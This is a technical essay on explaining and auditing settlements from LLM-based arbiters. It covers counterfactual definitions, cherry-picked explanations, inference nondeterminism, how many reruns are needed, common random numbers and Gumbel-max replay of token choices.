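An arbiter that maximizes something can have several best answers, which makes it unclear what "would have altered the settlement" means. Kurtz and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the phrase for linear optimization, where the quantity to optimize and the limits are weighted sums. In their example, a supplier wants to know how far to cut a product's price before a food-aid programme buys it. At some price, a basket with the product costs the same as the best basket without it. A supplier who cuts the price to that level may still sell nothing, because the software may select the other basket.

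A *weak* counterfactual makes a desired outcome one of the best answers. A *strong* counterfactual makes every best answer a desired one, so the choice of software no longer matters. A *relative* counterfactual only requires that a desired outcome be possible and nearly as good as the original optimum, within a chosen tolerance.

The definitions also apply to the Nash rule. In the division of test-rig and cluster time, B put 40 of its 100 points on the rig. Suppose A put 39 points there and so received no rig time and 83% of the cluster time. A asks what would have given it at least half of the rig time.

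- The weak answer is 40 points, where many packages tie. One of them gives each company half of both machines, but the software might still choose one with no rig time for A.
- The strong answer is anything above 40, because A then gets the whole rig. If A can enter fractions there is no smallest such number, since 40.1 works, 40.01 works too, and 40 itself does not. Kurtz and colleagues show that this can happen in linear problems as well.
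- The relative answer, with a tolerance of 2%, is that nothing needs to change. A package with half of the rig and 51% of the cluster for A lowers the product of the two companies' gains by only 1.6%.

The relative answer may be the most useful to A, because it shows that the arbiter came close to giving A what it wanted. But it is an argument for bending the rule, which would take B from 50 points to 49.4.

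The relative counterfactual is also by far the easiest to compute. Kurtz and colleagues found that computing one takes about as long as solving the original problem, whereas the weak and strong versions lead to problems that are intractable at realistic sizes. The inputs that qualify may also form separate regions, so a search that moves in small steps can stop at one region and miss a closer one.

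### "Why not the settlement I wanted?"

A could name the settlement it wanted and ask what was wrong with it, instead of asking about inputs. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'*, built a system that answers this question for a team dividing up tasks. Each task takes each person some effort, and everybody would like to do less.

The system simulates a negotiation. It makes the first offer, and if anyone rejects it, the next person in a fixed order offers whichever remaining allocation is cheapest for them. This continues until everyone accepts an offer or no allocations are left. The system works backwards through the tree of possible offers. It determines what people would do at the last offer, then what they would do one offer earlier if they foresaw this, and so on back to the first. People accept an offer if they can't expect a cheaper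 one by holding out. The system then proposes the resulting allocation.

The system knows everyone's true costs, but each person knows only their own and must guess the others'. Someone may therefore think of an alternative that looks cheaper and that they feel sure the others would accept. The paper assumes that people consider only alternatives in which one task changes hands. In one example, two people share five projects, and the person given the second and fifth asks why they can't have only the fifth. The system answers with a new tree, of length three, which starts from this alternative, leaves out the original allocation and uses the true costs. The tree shows who would reject the alternative and what offers would follow, and it ends with an allocation at least as costly to the person who asked.

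Zahedi and colleagues' proposition guarantees that such a tree always exists. They sketch a proof by arguing that if the alternative led to an outcome that everyone would accept and that had a lower cost for that person, the system would have proposed it. The guarantee depends on the costs being correct and on people bargaining as the model assumes. The proposition doesn't show that the alternative would be worse for the team.

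In the user studies, most participants thought the proposed allocation was fair. The first study had 38 students, and those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5: the tree, a bare statement that others would reject the alternative, and a list of everyone's costs for every allocation.

| Explanation | Cooking: clear | Cooking: convincing | Class project: clear | Class project: convincing |
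|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Assertion only | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All the costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The cooking scenario had three tasks and the class project had five, so the tree seems to have helped most when the full list was long. In a second study, 40 graduate students considered a paper-writing scenario, and those who objected saw only the tree. On average, these objectors found it understandable but only moderately convincing. The ratings come from the minority who objected, and none of them had to do the tasks, so they are weak evidence of how companies with money at stake would respond.

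A tree for A and B would also have to show accurately why B would refuse 40. B's lawsuit is worth 10, so B would much rather take 40 than sue. The tree could show only that B would hold out for 45, which depends on how the arbiter models patience and the order of offers. If the arbiter simply applied the formula, the calculation included no such offers, and the tree would be an explanation made up afterwards.

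### Who picks the counterfactual

A's question about the 60, like B's question about an equal split, has several true answers, each describing a change of the same size. An operator who wants few complaints has a reason to mention only A's own walk-away value, because an answer about B's lawsuit might lead A to ask for proof that the lawsuit was worth 10.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best one under the provider's own ranking. In its example, a lender that claims to prefer explanations with few changes tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been approved if she had been a man, which is one change instead of two.

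A more careful provider would look at the candidate changes before choosing how to rank them. Hinns and colleagues list five changes that would each turn a loan refusal into an approval. Ranking them by the number of inputs changed puts a change of income and gender first. Ranking them by straight-line distance on rescaled inputs puts a change of income, job type and age first, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the next closest. Both rankings are standard, so an outsider would find nothing wrong with either.

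Audits don't solve this. The researchers used census data to imitate a provider who avoided mentioning sex, marital status or family relationship while claiming to minimize the number of changes. An auditor would have found no discrepancies after checking the first 10 cases, and 8 after checking 100. In a quarter of the paired comparisons, the search that avoided the sensitive inputs gave explanations with fewer changes on average, because the standard search stops at the first answer it finds.

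The usual reply is to show several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. Their method produces them fairly easily, since searches from different random starting points often find different counterfactuals. They also warned that an input's absence from a counterfactual doesn't show that the input was irrelevant. A varied set would give A both the 30 and the 0. But somebody has to choose the set, and it can't be complete if there are many inputs. Huang and Grote point out that two changes may each fail alone but succeed together, so a full check has to cover combinations of changes, and ten yes-or-no facts have 1,023 of them.

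For the formula, the complete answer is that A receives 60 whenever there is a deal and A's walk-away value is 20 higher than B's. An operator who can state this rule doesn't need to pick examples. A simulated negotiation provides no such rule, so protection against selective examples has to come from the procedure. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing and disclosing the search method, ranking, random seeds and amount of computing in advance. Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals and rely on one even if it is not the smallest change. A could then ask for a rerun with B's figure at 5, or without B's claim to have approved the work late, even if the operator's search would not have reported either.

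## How much a settlement varies when nothing is changed

An operator can learn little from one rerun of a simulated negotiation without knowing how much the settlements vary when every input stays the same. Some of this variation comes from the model's random choice of words, and some from the way servers do arithmetic. Using a new version of the model, or a different model, can shift the whole range of settlements.

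### Random words, and why switching them off is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the text should be the same every time.

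In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab report asking a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

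The cause starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 and adds each 4 separately, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 both times and ends with 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

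A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is processing together in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics chip can add up one request's list from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single list among several cores and then adds their subtotals. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control.

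The differences are small and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Each later token depends on the text before it, so one changed word can change everything that follows.

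Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same answer. It attributes the change to the batch size instead. After He's team replaced the calculations with versions that ignore the batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Fixing the seed, the starting number for the random draws, would not have achieved this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed deals only with the randomness of sampling, so differences in the arithmetic need a separate fix.

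Longer texts offer more chances for a near tie. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One was a small reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with under 2 points for an ordinary model of similar size. Storing the numbers with more digits removed nearly all of this variation.

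A simulated negotiation is long too, and each model's messages become part of the other's input. If two tokens are nearly tied for the figure in A's opening offer, a rerun may pick the other one, and the model playing B then replies to a different offer. Setting the temperature to zero may only delay the point at which two runs diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that two runs of one agent typically first differed at the 5th token with normal sampling and at the 56th with temperature zero. Both points are early in a run of about a thousand tokens.

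### A new version or a different model

Repeated runs on one model can't show how another model would have decided. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test on 99 real disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the same files and rules that human jurors had used. ChatGPT found for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14. Claude's results were closer to the jurors'.

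The researchers then ran the same disputes through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. It reached the same decision as its predecessor in 88 cases, but ten of the other 11 decisions changed from favouring the customer to favouring the company. In one of them, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant for years, and the company had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version treated this as a strong sign of fraud. The newer one found the company's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the case.

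The article mentions no repeated runs, so some of the 11 changes may be due to chance, but their direction is unlikely to be. If the two versions had the same tendencies, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time. An operator who reruns A and B's dispute after an update can measure this kind of shift more precisely by running the new version many times, but can't remove it that way.

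### What repeated runs have shown

The best evidence on legal questions comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They had a language model condense each of 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 picked each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

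All three models are now old, and the researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, but the reasons the answers changed are still informative. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. A party who read only one of them could not have told that the next run might go the other way. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, so there was little sign of a shared set of impossible questions.

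More recent measurements come from AI judges, which are language models that pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Researchers use them to rank other models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran each of four judges ten times on the same comparisons, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. The flip rate, which is the chance that two runs of the same comparison disagree, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

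For the study's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate on the Arena-Hard collection of prompts was 4.9%. All ten runs agreed on seven of every eight comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from a coin toss. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes of the disagreement. The true rates may be higher, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of computing a new one. Anyone measuring how much an arbiter's settlements vary has to rule out stored answers too.

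In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found a much higher rate with a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a newer version of Arena-Hard. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts determined whether the outcome was a win, a tie or a loss. An identical rerun changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, although the total score moved by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

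That is reassuring for someone who ranks models over 500 prompts, or for an operator who wants to know whether an arbiter favours claimants in general, but it doesn't help A and B, who have only one dispute. Reruns also changed the outcome more often in close cases, 43% of the time when the judge had been evenly balanced between the two answers, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. Disputes that reach an arbiter are probably closer than average, since parties tend to settle the one-sided ones themselves.

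An arbiter whose outcomes change less between identical reruns is not necessarily better. When Yorke told the judge to give its verdict without reasoning, an identical rerun changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash left the total score almost unchanged but altered 38.3% of outcomes, far more than an identical rerun did.

### Whether negotiations vary more

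All of these studies measured single judgments, in which a model reads a file and gives a verdict. There is little evidence on negotiations that run over many turns. The closest is *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which ran 160 negotiation tasks three times and reports that the average score hardly varied between runs. But an average over many tasks can look steady even when the individual results vary widely. If each of the 160 results varied independently with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.4. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) repeated each of its language-model negotiations ten times to capture random variation, but it also reports pooled results, not how much the outcome of the same negotiation varied between runs.

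In a related setting, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim studied committees of models that discuss a question over several rounds and then make a recommendation (*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, 2026). Committees that ran on commercial services were unstable even at temperature zero. On the researchers' own deterministic set-up, identical reruns matched exactly, but small rewordings that kept the meaning often changed the final recommendation. Every counterfactual rerun changes some wording, so a deterministic server doesn't by itself make a single rerun informative.

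In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), pairs of models played simple games 100 times at temperature zero and behaved almost identically each time. In one of these games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player only chooses between cooperating and defecting, which leaves far less room for variation than open bargaining over a price. Results can also be stable because models negotiate by habit. In the simulated negotiations in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed the parties' priorities.

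To measure the spread, an operator has to repeat its own negotiations, using its own model and the kind of briefs it receives, because it can't use a figure from any of this work.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose repeated runs of A and B's simulated negotiation give A an average of 55 thousand with a standard deviation of 5 thousand, and the results follow a bell curve. About two thirds of the settlements then give A between 50 and 60 thousand. Suppose also that B's claim about the late approval lowers A's average by 5 thousand, so runs without it average 60 thousand.

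A single original run and a single rerun each have their own random error. The difference between them averages 5, but its standard deviation is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. With these figures, the difference has the wrong sign in 24% of comparisons, which would make it look as if B's claim had helped A.

This problem is worse because A is more likely to ask for an explanation after a bad run than after a good one. If A received 48, a rerun with nothing changed would give A more than 48 92% of the time, so almost any change A tries will seem to help.

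The remedy is to run both versions many times and compare the averages. If σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting, the number of runs needed on each side is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent shift to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, which statisticians call 80% power. With a standard deviation of 5 and a shift of 2, the answer is 98 runs on each side.

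| Shift to detect | Standard deviation 2.5 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 2 | 25 | 98 | 392 |
| 1 | 98 | 392 | 1,570 |

The smallest entries should be one or two runs higher, because the operator also has to estimate the standard deviation from those runs. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many runs.

The number of runs needed depends on the spread, which a few repeats estimate poorly. Five repeats that give A 55, 52, 58, 54 and 56 have a standard deviation of 2.2, which suggests that detecting a shift of 2 would take about 20 runs on each side. But the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.4, and at the upper end the operator would need about 160 runs on each side.

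An operator who measures the spread once, on the original inputs, still cannot answer each question with a single rerun. Even if the operator knew the original average perfectly, detecting a shift of 2 would take 49 reruns. The changed input may also alter the spread. In Yorke's experiment, the share of outcomes that changed on an identical rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%, depending on the judge's instructions.

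### What to report

The average of several runs can be a settlement that none of them produced. If A gets 50 in half the runs and 60 in the other half, the average is 55 and the standard deviation is 5, but no run ends at 55. A chart of all the results would show the two groups, and the operator could then read the transcripts to find where the negotiations diverged.

The report also needs an interval and a clear statement of whether it covers the average or individual settlements. After 100 repeats with a standard deviation of 5 thousand, the operator knows A's average to within about 1 thousand either way, at 95% confidence. Individual settlements still run from about 45 to 65 thousand. If the report gives only "55, plus or minus 1", A will wrongly conclude that its award of 48 was a malfunction.

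Some simulated negotiations end without a deal, and a report needs to list these separately. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports both how often its language-model negotiators reached a match and how well they did, based on 40 simulated days for each model and role. Leaving out the impasses can reverse a conclusion. Suppose A receives 55 on average when there is a deal, and 10% of runs end in an impasse, which leaves A with the 20 from its lawsuit. A's overall average is 51.5. If A then adds an aggressive argument to its brief, and deals improve to 58 but impasses rise to 25% of runs, the overall average falls to 48.5. From the completed deals alone, A would conclude that the argument had helped.

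The share of runs that end in impasse is also hard to measure precisely. If 10 runs out of 100 end without a deal, the true rate could be from about 6% to 17%. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% with the same 80% power, the operator would need about 680 runs in each group.

### Binding the parties to one run

If an arbiter runs a negotiation once and binds the parties to the result, the settlement depends partly on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child-custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. A simulated negotiation is somewhat less arbitrary than a coin toss, because the parties' inputs can still affect the odds. If A's results average 55 with a standard deviation of 5, A has only about a 2% chance of getting less than 45. But whether A gets 50 or 60 is luck, so A's arguments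 can't explain the difference.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel runs, only one of which decided which goods actually changed hands. Two of the runs had the same set-up, with the same model for everyone, but *Project Deal* doesn't report how far prices differed between them. In its most striking contrast, a broken bicycle sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another, but the seller had a stronger model in one run than in the other, so the gap doesn't measure how much prices vary by chance.

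There is a case for accepting this random variation, since both companies are equally exposed to it, they can agree to it in advance, and human decisions vary too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two committees of a machine-learning conference reviewed the same 166 papers. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. However, an operator can run a model on the same case 25 times with no memory of the earlier runs, which is impossible with a human judge, so the variation is avoidable and harder to justify.

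When the settlement is a sum of money, the simplest way to reduce this variation is to pay the average of several runs. The average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 5 for a single run. A and B each expect the same amount as before with much less risk, so any company that dislikes risk should prefer the average. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to count a run that ends in an impasse.

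Averaging works less well for packages. Suppose A gives 70 of its 100 priority points to the test rig and B gives 60 of its 100 to the computing cluster. If half the runs give A the rig and B the cluster, and the other half do the reverse, the average package gives each company half of each machine. That is worth 50 points to each company, while the first deal is worth 70 to A and 60 to B. Here the operator would do better to choose one of the actual deals by a rule fixed in advance.

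The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. If someone can keep rerunning the negotiation and choose which result counts, picking A's best result from ten runs will give A almost 63 on average. A deterministic server makes a run repeatable, but that run may still be unusual.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose that a result that can vary between runs should take effect only after it passes conditions set before the run. They developed the idea for software changes, where tests can establish whether a result is acceptable. For A and B, the conditions might be that the shares add up to 100 and that each company gets at least its walk-away value. Every award to A between 20 and 90 would pass, so the check would catch errors, but chance would still determine which award in that range A received. Mandl and colleagues recognise that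 different runs may produce different acceptable results, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review when the stakes are high.

Wolters Kluwer's article goes further and recommends a panel of different models, perhaps dozens, so that their individual leanings average out. Its authors hold senior positions at Kleros, a company that settles disputes with panels of human jurors, so they have some stake in the answer. A panel also cannot average out a leaning that its members share. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three human examiners and 26 language models grade the same Thai bar-exam answers. On five of the 15 answers, the grading rules left a gap, and the examiners split two to one over how to fill it. Of the 26 models, 22 graded at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's.

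## Holding the randomness fixed between runs

Comparing the averages of many runs shows whether an input matters, but it takes a lot of computing and doesn't explain the particular run that produced A's award. An operator can instead give the original run and the changed run the same random choices, so that any difference between them comes from the changed input. To do this, the operator has to control the randomness in both the choice of words and the server's arithmetic.

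### Making the model repeatable

If rounding depends on how busy the server is, two runs can diverge even when every random draw matches. Thinking Machines Lab solved this with batch-invariant computation, in which the chip adds up each list of numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The fixed order rules out shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes, so the model runs more slowly. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 after the lab sped up part of the calculation.

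The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34%. In the developers' 50 trials of the same prompts in batches of varying size, normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while deterministic mode always gave one. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes the random choice of words repeatable at temperatures above zero. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the seed also works with deterministic mode off, but rounding can then still change a word.

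Batch-invariant computation slows down every request in the batch, including those that don't need it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together in SGLang. The server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to go through the slower calculations.

Their own system, LLM-42, relies on the fact that most calculations on the chip add numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same. It first generates text in the normal, fast way, then rechecks the last few dozen tokens in a separate pass that always has the same size and therefore rounds in the same way. If the recheck gives the same tokens, the user receives them. If not, LLM-42 discards everything from the first mismatch onwards, inserts the token from the recheck and continues from there. Only requests that require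 repeatability go through this check, so the server with 11 requests still produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed the check, LLM-42 rewrote at most 11% of the tokens.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, filling any empty places with dummy requests. On three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant computation. The dummy requests waste computation when there are few real ones. With only one real request, CORUN was slower than batch-invariant computation at batch sizes above 64.

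The two teams got different results for LLM-42 when every request needed a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, all with one small model. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant computation. In their tests, it discarded 18% of its tokens on a small model and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. They suggest that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different parts. CORUN is probably better for running hundreds of reruns at once, and LLM-42 for producing a single repeatable award on a busy shared server.

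CORUN's guarantee covers only runs of the same model on the same hardware and software, with the work split among the chips in the same way. An operator who wants to reproduce A's award a year later has to keep this whole setup as well as the inputs.

Repeatability also doesn't show whether a run is typical. Suppose the arbiter ran A and B's negotiation once, with seed 42, and A received 48 thousand. On a repeatable server, anyone who reruns it with seed 42 will get 48 thousand again. With other seeds, A's results will still average 55 thousand, with a standard deviation of 5 thousand. If a hundred reruns with seed 42 agree, that confirms the operator reported the run correctly, but it isn't evidence that the parties' inputs usually lead to 48 thousand, which the operator can only test by varying the seed.

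### Sharing the random draws

With a repeatable model, the operator can run the original and changed inputs in pairs, using a different seed for each pair but the same seed within it. People who work with simulations call this technique common random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, who write mainly about simulated epidemics, give the variance of the average difference over M pairs:

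(Var₁ + Var₀ − 2 Cov) / M

Var₁ and Var₀ are the variances of A's share with and without the change. Cov is the covariance between the two shares, which is positive if the draws that favour A in one version tend to favour A in the other. Unrelated runs have a covariance of zero.

In the running example, both standard deviations are 5, so both variances are 25. With independent draws, a single difference has a variance of 50. If sharing the draws gives a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 20 and the variance of the difference falls to 10. The operator then needs about 20 pairs, or 40 runs, to detect a shift of 2 thousand, instead of the 196 runs needed with independent draws.

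| Correlation within a pair | Variance of one difference | Pairs needed to detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 65 | 128 |
| 0 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 5 |

In practice the last row needs a few more pairs, because five differences give a poor estimate of their own spread.

Single comparisons also become more reliable. B's claim about the late approval lowers A's average by 5. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two runs, the share of comparisons that point in the wrong direction falls from 24% to about 6%.

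The 0.8 is only an assumption. To find the real figure, an operator can run a few dozen pairs and calculate the standard deviation of the differences. If it is about 7.1, as with independent runs, sharing the draws has not helped. The average difference is still a fair estimate, because pairing affects only its precision.

### Why the same seed is not enough

A seed determines a list of random numbers, and the program takes the next number on the list whenever it needs one. Suppose the list begins 0.31, 0.86, 0.12, 0.57. In the original run, the model playing A writes a message of two tokens, so the program uses the third number, 0.12, to pick the first token of B's reply. In the changed run, A's message is one token longer, so the program uses 0.57 to pick that token instead. Every later choice in the changed run also uses a different number from its counterpart in the original, although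 both runs have the same seed.

Buffalo and colleagues show how sharing a seed between runs can go wrong, using a model of two people who can't infect each other. The program draws a random number to decide whether the first person catches a disease and, if so, draws another for the incubation period. Then it draws a number for the second person. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program skips the incubation draw, so the second person gets the second number in the sequence instead of the third. The simulation may then show that vaccinating the first person made the second ill. The covariance between the two runs' results can even turn negative, in which case sharing a seed gives a noisier estimate of the vaccine's effect than using independent seeds.

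A partial remedy is to keep a separate list for each kind of event. The arbiter could have one list for A's model and another for B's, so that a longer message from A would no longer shift B's draws, though it would still shift all of A's own later draws.

Buffalo and colleagues address this by calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event that needs it, such as "B's model, third message, token 12". An extra event elsewhere can't change the numbers other events get, because the program doesn't take them in order from a list. Random number generators that work this way already exist, and some are about as fast as ordinary ones.

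Someone has to decide what counts as the same event in both runs. In Buffalo and colleagues' example, a patient with a clinic appointment sees a different health worker in the changed scenario. The random draw for infection could be tied to the appointment, in which case it stays the same, or to the pair of patient and health worker, in which case it changes. An arbiter's designer similarly has to choose whether to tie a draw to B's third message or to B's first reply about the late approval. The draw's name also has to leave out anything the change can affect. If it included A's latest offer, for example, every draw would change as soon as the offer did.

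A placebo test can reveal mistakes in holding the randomness fixed. In the epidemic model, the operator adds a vaccine with no effect. The program makes an extra draw for each vaccinated person, but nobody's risk changes, so the results should be identical to those without the vaccine. Any difference means that the draws no longer line up between runs, although identical results don't rule out mistakes. For an arbiter, the placebo would be an extra step that draws random numbers and discards them. Adding an irrelevant sentence to A's brief wouldn't work, because any sentence can change a language model's probabilities.

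*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares shared and independent draws in a simulation of eight crews and aircraft fighting a fire that spreads partly at random. The simulator can return to any moment and replay one step without one agent's work, to measure how much burning that work prevented. The work can't increase burning, so the true value is never negative. None of the measurements were negative with shared draws, but 46.9% were with independent draws, and the variance was 934 times larger. In many cases the agent's work had no effect, but the variance was still 677 times larger when Moghaddasi counted only cases where removing the work changed something.

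These figures come from replays of a single step. Moghaddasi also replayed fires to the end after changing one agent's action, again with shared draws. With 16 replays per action, the noise was about as large as the effect, and in one case 256 replays were still too few to rank the agent's possible actions. A settlement comes at the end of a negotiation, so an operator should expect results closer to those of the full replays.

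### Replaying the choice of words

In a simulated negotiation, most of the random draws decide which token comes next. Software can make this choice with the Gumbel-max method, which has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of each possible token's probability.
2. Add a random number to each one, drawn separately from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve).
3. Pick the token with the highest total.

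This method picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses it to replay a text with one part changed. The software saves the state of the random number generator at every token so that it can reproduce the random numbers. After the change, it recalculates the probabilities, adds the same random numbers and again picks the highest total.

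Suppose the model playing A is about to make its opening demand and considers 60, 70 and 80. In the original run it opens at 70. The operator then deletes the sentence about staff hours from A's brief, which might change the probabilities a little or a lot:

| Opening | Random number | Original probability (total) | After a small change | After a large change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.50 (−0.59) | 0.55 (−0.50) | 0.70 (−0.26) |
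| 70 | 0.9 | 0.30 (−0.30) | 0.28 (−0.37) | 0.20 (−0.71) |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.20 (−1.21) | 0.17 (−1.37) | 0.10 (−1.90) |

After the small change, 70 still has the highest total, so the opening stays the same. After the large change, the model opens at 60.

The method guarantees counterfactual stability, which means that a replay can choose a different token only if the ratio of that token's probability to the original token's has increased. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, a model chooses token A over token B when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If a change raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, the replay must choose A again.

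Simpler ways of drawing tokens lack this property. One is to lay the options along a line from 0 to 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and see where a single random number lands. With the original probabilities, 0.52 lands in the stretch for 70, which runs from 0.50 to 0.80. If the probabilities for 60, 70 and 80 change to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the stretch for 60 reaches 0.55, so the same 0.52 gives 60, even though the probability of 70 grew by a larger factor than that of 60.

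Many systems drop the least likely tokens before sampling one, so the guarantee no longer holds in general. This may not matter much in practice. Chatzi and colleagues tested two small models on 2,000 prompts and found that reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones, whether or not the models dropped tokens.

The method can also uncover effects that a comparison of groups would miss. Chatzi and colleagues had a model invent 114 people with census details, and the men and women had the same median income. They then switched each person's sex and reran the model with the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. An operator could use this technique to test whether a party's name or nationality affects its settlement.

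If the operator didn't save the random numbers, it can partly reconstruct them. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, draw random numbers that would have produced the text the model actually wrote. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the operator gets a range of possible replays instead of one. The operator also needs the model's probabilities for every possible token, which commercial services don't usually provide in full.

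*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) adds a control for how strongly the reconstructed random numbers pull the new text towards the old. At the neutral setting of 1, they have the same weight as in ordinary sampling. The method is meant to show students improved versions of their own essays, and a stronger pull keeps more of the student's wording. The control would be dangerous in an explanation of a settlement, because an operator who turned it up could make almost any input look irrelevant. The replay would tend to repeat the original negotiation whatever the briefs said.

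### When the two dialogues diverge

Replaying the random numbers doesn't keep two texts the same for long if the change affects the probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everyone she loves. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve and replayed the same random numbers. The story stayed the same for a few sentences, but then Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost love, and they were happily reunited. The name had nothing to do with the plot, but it shifted the probabilities enough to change one choice, and the rest of the story followed from that.

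Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same drift after editing a model to place the Louvre in Rome. In one replay, the museum's founding date and founder changed along with the city.

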